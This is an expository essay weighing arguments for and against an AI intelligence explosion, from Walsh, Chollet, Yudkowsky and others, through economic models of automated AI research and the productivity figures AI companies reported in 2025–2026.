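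The argument from limits is that physical laws constrain any thinking machine, and that intelligence may have further limits nobody has discovered. Walsh conceded that humans are probably not near these limits, but saw little reason to assume that the limits are far above us. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several points at which growth might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Progress might also stop well below that level because of limits in silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because the first AI in the series had a flaw that its successors inherited. Ord criticises people who assume that an explosion would end only at perfect rationality. Any of these limits could stop growth eventually, but none of them prevents a steep rise beforehand.

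### Computational complexity

Walsh's last argument is that even exponential growth in computing is not enough to solve some problems. Suppose a computer takes a day to find the best arrangement of 50 blocks on a chip, and each additional block doubles the time.

| Speed of the computer | Blocks it can arrange in about a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 60 |
| 1 million | 70 |
| 1 billion | 80 |

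A thousandfold increase in speed is ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and each doubling lets the machines handle one more block. In Yudkowsky's halving series, the machines become a million times faster in just under four years. At that point they would be two minutes from infinite speed, but could handle only 20 more blocks than at the start.

But engineers seldom need the best possible arrangement. Simulated annealing finds good chip layouts without trying every one, and clever methods sometimes find the best answer even to problems that look hopeless. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. If the time needed had doubled with every point, no computer could have finished. A better algorithm helped far more than a faster machine would have, which counts in favour of an explosion driven by smarter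 designers and against one driven by speed.

Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI mostly works by shortcuts, but he argued that for some problems even the shortcuts have limits, so a superhuman machine could not solve them well. He also mentioned undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, such as telling whether any given program will ever finish running. People cannot solve these either, so a machine could fail at them and still be far better than people at research.

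### Chollet on bodies, cultures and steady science

Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in November 2017. "Intelligence is situational", he wrote in the summary that Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reprints, and "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He reached the conclusion in several stages:

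- Every intelligent system is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.
- A brain needs the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities.
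- People with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world, so their surroundings must be what holds them back.
- No single person could build an AI. Civilisation does it, using books, computers and mathematics that took many lifetimes to create. An AI would be one more contributor, no more able than a single human to design its own superior.

Chollet thought that civilisation already improves its own ability to solve problems, so the loop has been running for centuries, and that it had produced steady progress instead of an explosion. He had made this claim in 2012 in *The Singularity is not coming*, where he wrote that scientific progress looked roughly linear in every field he knew. By 2017 he was also citing physics, which he judged had advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

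Science used far more people and money in the later period. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet treats the rapidly growing number of scientific papers as a measure of the resources science consumes, not as a sign of acceleration. He attributes the steady pace of progress to friction. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training, work in narrower fields, and find it harder to keep up with one another. Improving one part of the system also makes another part the bottleneck.

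### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that Chollet had not shown an explosion to be impossible, but he did not try to prove that one would happen.

His answer to the "no free lunch" theorem is that the average covers every possible world, including worlds of pure noise in which the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. He illustrated this with tosses of a coin that may be biased:

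- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on the 73% coin, and it adapts to any other coin.
- A person can also notice that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule merely settles on a one-in-three chance of heads.
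- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method named after the same Ray Solomonoff, would find any pattern that a short program can generate. No real computer could run it.

Each method on the list copes with a wider range of worlds than the one before, and "more general" need only mean that. People, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. This seems to answer the theorem completely, but it leaves open whether all minds can be ranked in one order. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this idea the linear model of intelligence and disputes it. An AI might be far ahead of people in some respects and still fail at tasks that seem obvious to them.

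Yudkowsky thought the evidence from human geniuses was weak because human brains are all nearly alike. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and nobody could have inferred from them that humans would reach the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had just taught itself the board game Go. In three days, without studying human games, it had overtaken the skill that generations of players had built up. He argued that this should not have been possible if culture were essential to every ability.

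He answered the claim that only a whole civilisation can build an AI by citing a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Many minds joined by slow conversation can do worse than one slightly better mind. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but could run no new experiments in physics or biology, would speed up progress in AI perhaps fiftyfold. He offered no data for this figure, which mainly shows that he expected most of the thousandfold gain to be lost.

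Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about science than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, though he blamed human bureaucracies for this. He rejected Chollet's general claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, citing the world economy as a counterexample. That example refutes the general claim but does not show that science accelerates. Boaz Barak, in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, but thought that science does accelerate, because each advance supplies tools for the next. He expected better tools to sustain this acceleration without any need for simulated geniuses.

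### AI results since 2017

A single language model can now write essays, computer programs and circuit code. Chollet's 2017 description of AI systems as extremely specialised, each built for one narrow task such as Go or sorting pictures, is therefore out of date. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to test the ability to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles, and he regards it as the simplest possible check for this ability. In a comment that Willison reprints on his weblog, Chollet says that failing it means a near-total inability to deal with new situations. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since verified scores of about 98%, so it is hard to maintain that AI can only be narrow.

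The same results favour Chollet on culture. Language models acquired their abilities from a vast amount of human writing, which is the external intelligence he had in mind. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games overnight to find out which moves win. Few other subjects are like that. The agents that design processors also depend on simulators and layout tools that engineers spent decades building.

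Evidence from protein folding supports both men. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked, as a challenge, whether a superhuman AI could fail to solve the problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was not a superintelligence, largely solved one part of it, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over half a century.

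None of these results settles whether an AI can build a better AI on its own. Large companies built all of these systems with many researchers and a great deal of computing power, so the systems are achievements of the collective process that Chollet described. The results show how capable the contributors to that process can become, but not how much faster the process runs.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

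Kevin Kelly had made a narrower objection in a 2008 essay, *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly argued that no mind could deduce how the human body works just by reading all the existing research, or work out a fusion reactor in a day from past experiments. He pointed out that somebody has to run new experiments, and that cells grow at their own speed. He accepted that AI would accelerate science and that simulations would replace some laboratory work.

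Thought can greatly reduce the need for experiments without eliminating it. Suppose that one of 1,024 materials has a property that chip makers need, and that each experiment takes a month. Testing the materials one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, or 43 years. A cleverer researcher might find an experiment that tests half of the remaining materials together, and would then need only ten experiments, or ten months. But an experiment with two possible results can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the candidates. So if nothing already known favours one material over another, no researcher, however intelligent, can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten experiments.

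*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* reports a stricter limit from a simulation in which software agents search for improvements by testing ideas one at a time. An agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one. If a superintelligent agent picks the best idea 90% of the time and an ordinary agent 10% of the time, the superintelligent agent can never be more than nine times faster than the ordinary one, however many useless ideas there are. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were about a hundred times faster.

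The limit of nine comes from the chosen percentages. If ordinary researchers picked the best idea only 1% of the time, the limit would be 90. The agents also cannot invent quicker tests or learn about several ideas at once, as the researcher with 1,024 materials did to save 42 years. The simulation does support Kelly's central point, because the time per test sets a minimum that better choices cannot reduce. This limits how fast the loop can run, by an amount that depends on the subject. Kelly's objection is therefore strong for medicine and new chip materials and much weaker for software, where a computer can run many of the tests itself.

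### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but better knowledge, tools and organisation let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the word "intelligence" is used too loosely in forecasts about superintelligence, and that the important question is how much power AI systems get. The systems' owners can limit that power by restricting what the systems may do, even as they become more capable.

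Yudkowsky had in effect accepted a change of vocabulary in 2017. He wrote that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can "call it what you like". But the distinction between intelligence and power matters for what an explosion would cause. A loop that improves software inside a data centre needs computers and electricity, which its owners may supply, so it could run for a long time without the AI gaining any power outside. Narayanan and Kapoor's point doesn't rule out such a loop. Anyone who predicts that it would transform or endanger the world still has to explain how greater ability would become greater power. Vinge's prisoner who outthinks his guards is more an illustration of that step than an argument for it.

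### Felten's chess ratings

Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out his argument in early 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He began by ruling out growth faster than exponential, because a growth rate cannot become infinite. That doesn't follow, since super-exponential growth can be finite at every date, but his main argument doesn't depend on this step.

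He observed that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially but does not make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power had grown about 60% a year, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, without changing the basic conditions of human life, because the returns from turning it into things people value diminish sharply.

Felten's example from AI was chess. For more than thirty years the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in almost a straight line, although hardware power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved about as fast. Felten reasoned that if designing machines were like playing chess, the rate of improvement would be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine that gains one unit a year at level 10 would gain two a year at level 100 and three at level 1,000. It would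 take about 55 years to climb from 10 to 100, and another 340 to reach 1,000.

He thought it very plausible that machine design has returns of this kind, though he said nobody could be sure. He concluded that believers in the Singularity have to show why it doesn't.

The straight line depends on the choice of scale, as it did in the chess evidence Thorstad cited. Ord traces this to the model behind the Elo ratings, in which every player has a strength and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. A player's rating is the logarithm of their strength, so the same improvement in chess programs is linear in rating and exponential in strength.

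This removes most of Felten's evidence but does not affect his equation. In the equation, the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached, so measuring the later machines on another scale would not make them arrive any sooner. But chess does not show that machine design follows the equation.

### What survives a change of scale

Walsh had raised the problem of scale too, as a "quibble" before his six arguments. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if the scale is logarithmic, so he assumed that a reasonable scale exists. The problem is larger than a quibble, because much of the vocabulary in this dispute depends on the scale, including percentage growth, the statement that a machine is "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people, and even acceleration. A score that goes 1, 1,024, 59,049 and about a million over four years rises by more each year, but its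 logarithm (to base 2) goes 0, 10, 15.8 and 20, rising by less each year.

Other facts stay the same when the scale changes. If one system is better than another, it is better on every scale that preserves their order. New systems appear on the same dates, so generation times don't change either. If ability goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does so at the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does. He shows that similar measures always agree about whether there is a finite-time singularity, though they can disagree about whether growth is super-exponential.

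Measures that are not similar can disagree even about infinity. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which engineers often use to measure reliability. The figures here are for illustration:

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
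| 5 | 100% | no finite value |

The last column has a finite-time singularity in year 5, but the only change that year is that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where physicists' first equations went to infinity. It took them decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

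He gives the same warning about the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that an AI system can complete about half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Unlimited computing power would not guarantee general superiority either, since AI might remain weak in fields where nobody can score its answers automatically.

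### Which arguments could stop the loop

| Argument | Effect if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Gains halve each round (Walsh) | Rules out an explosion |
| Better machines are no better at improving AI (Walsh) | Rules out an explosion |
| Machine design has logarithmic returns (Felten) | Rules out an explosion |
| A faster dog is still a dog (Walsh) | Rules out superintelligence from speed alone, if the starting machine lacks the necessary abilities |
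| Physics and complexity set limits (Walsh) | Limits how far growth can go |
| Thought cannot replace experiments (Kelly) | Limits how fast growth can be, more in some fields than others |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings (Chollet) | Slows the loop wherever the surroundings improve more slowly than the machines |
| Growth depends on the scale (Walsh, Ord) | Requires advocates to name what is growing |
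| Intelligence is not power (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Requires a separate argument about the effects on the world |

The three arguments that could rule out an explosion are all claims about how much each improvement helps with the next. Walsh and Felten gave reasons to take them seriously, but their evidence comes from speech recognition, chess and human IQ, where no system was designing its successor.

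Advocates can answer the demand to name what is growing, because the feedback loop provides a natural scale, the amount of research a machine does in a day. On that scale, doubling a machine's ability halves the time it needs for the next piece of work, apart from any bottlenecks. The condition that r must be above 1 relies on this scale. If someone measured ability by its square root instead, r would halve even though the machines had not changed.

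## AI laboratories automating their own research, 2025–2026

Most recent work on the feedback loop concerns AI research itself, because much of that research is software. When researchers find a better training method, they can use it without waiting for a factory. Training a large model takes months, whereas a full round of the loop took about 29 months for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

### Eth and Davidson's model of a software explosion

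In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They ask whether better software alone could then keep progress accelerating if the number of computers stayed fixed.

They begin with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the researchers have written enough papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many researchers. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises:

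| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case progress slows down, because the difficulty of writing papers grows faster than the workforce. In the second, the doublings take eight months in total, after which efficiency becomes infinite. If each doubling took twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months. This is the dividing line between the two cases, where r, the returns to research, equals 1, and the second case requires r to be above 1.

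AI systems do not yet do all the research, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from research done by humans. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Their most relevant figure, from Epoch AI, is a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

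These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they largely miss new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. But because human researchers also had more computing power every year, which let them run more and larger experiments, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of computers.

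That range includes very different futures. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.5, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and software improves about 13-fold in the first year. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the modeled software level becomes infinite in less than three and a half months. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no human obstacles, and say they hesitated to give a number. The data on past software don't narrow this down much, because the adjustments to the data are as large as the differences the data are supposed to settle.

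A fizzle could still be fast. They calculate that an r of 0.7 would bring a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first year, which they consider broadly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress. This improvement would come when AI systems could already do all AI research.

Training time is another obstacle. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the runs never take more than 20 months in total. A company could do this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make the next run a third as long and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. However, their calculation requires runs to keep shrinking towards zero, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* Ord says this is very unlikely.

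### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Experts disagree widely about how much automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more computers. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute part of the disagreement to differing views on how much software improvements depend on computing power. Millions of automated researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same computers to test their ideas.

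Economists describe this with the terms complements and substitutes. Suppose a laboratory has 10 researchers and enough computing power for 10 experiments a month. If every finding takes one researcher and one experiment, the two are perfect complements, and the laboratory would still produce 10 findings a month after hiring 990 more researchers. They are perfect substitutes if a researcher can work out by thought alone what an experiment would have shown, so that any two researchers, any two experiments, or one of each produce a finding. The enlarged laboratory would then produce 505 findings a month.

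Real research lies somewhere between these cases. Economists measure its position with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Above 1 the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. The table uses the standard formula, with both inputs equally important at the start and computing power held fixed:

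| Elasticity | Output with 10 times as many researchers | With 100 times as many | With a million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 320,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's go back to 2014. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of computing power, and the amount of computing power used for research. They then looked at how the companies' mix of computing power and staff changed with relative prices.

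The first version of their model counts computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily replace computing power. The second version uses the same companies' records but counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers can't replace computing power at all.

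The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, while the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages. That cost rose because the companies' largest models grew so quickly, and the second version prices an experiment of similar size. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. In the first version, they seem to have done so because computing had become cheaper. In the second, they seem to have kept paying for large experiments as the cost rose because they couldn't do without them.

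If the first result is right, a software explosion again depends on whether r is above 1. If the second is right, extra AI researchers soon achieve nothing, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if it could already have done so with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so their second result would count heavily against a software explosion.

The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. The weakest input is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to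 experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong. The second result is more vulnerable to this problem, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

The choice between the two versions also depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments does not change the long-run result. To change it, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as models grew.

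### An estimate of the whole loop

Another approach is to measure the strength of the whole loop without modelling every part. Tom Cunningham of METR, which measures AI time horizons, tried this with eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI could keep its own progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power from outside. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", which they define as a finite-time singularity.

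The strength of their loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

1. The returns to research, r. The economists use a common estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that each year developers can reach a given level of ability with a third of the computing power. Research inputs also roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.
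2. How much efficiency raises ability. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. How much ability raises research effort, which hardly anyone has measured.

The third number is unknown, so they calculate how large it has to be. When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, so AI has to double the research effort by the time efficiency doubles. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more effort per point.

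They then roughly estimate the real figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times, so the next doubling would take about a third longer and the loop would fizzle out.

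The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. One reason to distrust it is that a METR study of early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. A later METR survey of technical workers gave self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the first number is uncertain too. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5-fold, for the basic training of the largest models, to 10-fold for all software improvements combined. This table gives the strength of the loop under different combinations, keeping the paper's other figures:

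| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it uses the fastest estimate of software progress and the productivity figure that the economists distrust most. Their conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself therefore seems reasonable, but it is far from secure because the estimates differ by a factor of ten between the corners of the table. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), an informal note on the work, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

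The loop also seems to be getting stronger. As the economists note, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the figure for the latest models. The same problem affects r, because OpenAI has recently devoted much more computing power to AI agents that write research code. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year while software improves at the old rate, r has fallen below 1.

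### Naam's estimate of the missing strength

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates this with Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which his estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and a self-sustaining loop has a strength of at least 1. Cunningham's own figures give 0.56, so by that estimate the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

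The third number in the model could account for the whole gap. If the other two stay the same, Naam's range corresponds to AI that has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, rather than four times. That range is close to the lower end of what workers reported in METR's survey, so his estimate is plausible.

He assumes that progress in AI research keeps getting harder, so just maintaining the same pace takes exponentially more money and computing power and may require better AI. He also argues that real research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest, and that there are no signs of runaway acceleration. But he expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

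The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay on the blog that published Naam's. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years, and that persistence will bring similar gains. The comparison is strongest for research that a computer can score quickly. It is weaker where testing an idea means training a large model, which can occupy a data centre for three months, because mathematical proofs don't require such experiments.

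### How an acceleration could stay partial

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the software involved. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 million dollars, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from 100 million to 50.5 million, and further work on the cheaper process can save at most another 0.5 million. The loop stalls unless AI also learns to improve the expensive one. Some software also has little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

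Better algorithms may also need larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress has mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement works only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times more capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected computers to grow, and could look for other kinds if computers stopped growing.

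A third possibility is that AI becomes extremely good at a narrow set of tasks, such as making training cheaper, while its wider abilities improve slowly. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills. Computers can easily check code and mathematics, so AI might improve quickly at these while making little difference to work whose results are hard to score. Progress would accelerate in one part of AI, but this wouldn't produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which covers virtually all domains. The economists note that the acceleration could still spread if a narrow system discovered, for example, how to make models learn from far less data.

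### What the companies report

The missing third number depends on information that only the AI companies have. They have published a good deal in 2026, though each figure measures something different:

| Company | Reported figure | How the company measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Count of code | Measures quantity, not quality |
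| Anthropic | Staff about 4 times as productive with Claude | Survey of its own staff | Self-reported |
| Anthropic | Claude made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models | Comparison of choices made by Claude and by researchers | Covers individual decisions, not whole projects |
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Depends on what counts as leading |
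| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on internal coding agents up 100-fold in six months | Record of computing use | Measures input, not results |
| OpenAI | Has built an "automated research intern" | Its own tests of research tasks | People still choose the research |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A model that writes long programs can increase the amount of code without improving anything. OpenAI's 100-fold rise sounds larger than it is, because a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. The rise does show that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth a lot of computing power that its researchers could have used for experiments.

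Anthropic published the 26% figure in September 2026, in a post on how to measure the pace of AI development. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The figure doesn't mean that research became 26% faster. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work and people take just as long over the rest, research would speed up by only a third even if Claude did its part instantly.

OpenAI announced its research intern in the same month, in the post *Research acceleration*. The post defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, carry out a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam and other sceptics take such data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of research.

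All these figures come from the companies themselves, which chose the measures, collected the data and decided what to publish. Each company has a commercial reason to appear ahead, but also some reason to be careful, since evidence of a runaway feedback loop would invite regulation.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, which is the closest thing to an outside check. METR examined unpublished Anthropic data and found that the company's progress had accelerated in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because it relies on Anthropic's internal index of ability instead of the public ECI. Still, at least for Anthropic, the report weakens Naam's argument that there is no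 sign of acceleration.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Woodhouse's personal newsletter, *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the company has since acknowledged that it could be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. A doubled pace would not show whether r is above 1, because in Eth and Davidson's model progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, whether or not it later slows down. The two cases differ only afterwards, in whether each doubling takes less time than the last or more.

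Other companies now say the loop is already under way. Another newsletter, therandomarchivist, reports in *2027* that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the "RSI treadmill", with researchers and models building the next models together. Later that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up its training and releases. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. These are also the companies' own statements about themselves, and none includes a figure for the loop's strength.

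### The warning of September 2026 and the missing validation

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues), also compares the delays in the software and hardware loops.

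According to the Israeli news site Srugim, the paper warns that a single organisation could control a digital workforce equal to millions of top researchers. New methods of attack might then appear faster than countries could build defences. People would understand less about how AI systems were being made, and a company or state with a large lead could gain extraordinary power. The researchers want governments to require regular reports on AI research, place independent auditors inside companies, limit how fast advanced systems may improve, and draw up emergency plans. They fear that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

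The opposite complaint is that the hypothesis lacks evidence. In 2025, critics objected that nobody had validated Good's argument in the sixty years since he published it.

The companies' figures support part of the warning. AI does a growing share of the work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's report suggests that it has made research faster at one of them. But a company could have the millions of digital researchers that the paper describes and still see no explosion, because their effect depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would only double the output of a laboratory with fixed computing power. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, they would multiply it about 320,000 times.

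Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, as the critics say, but for nearly all of those sixty years machines did almost none of the research into better machines, so there was no closed loop to observe. The lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including Good's own, but it does little to show that an explosion is impossible. Since 2025 the companies have been running a partial test, which suggests that AI can speed up AI research, as Good's argument requires. The test has not shown that each gain is large enough to produce another of comparable size, and the best available calculation suggests that the gains were still too small.

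Experts are similarly divided. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. The first answer means only that they thought an explosion was possible. METR asked a more specific question in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave an 8% chance. Both forecasts predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

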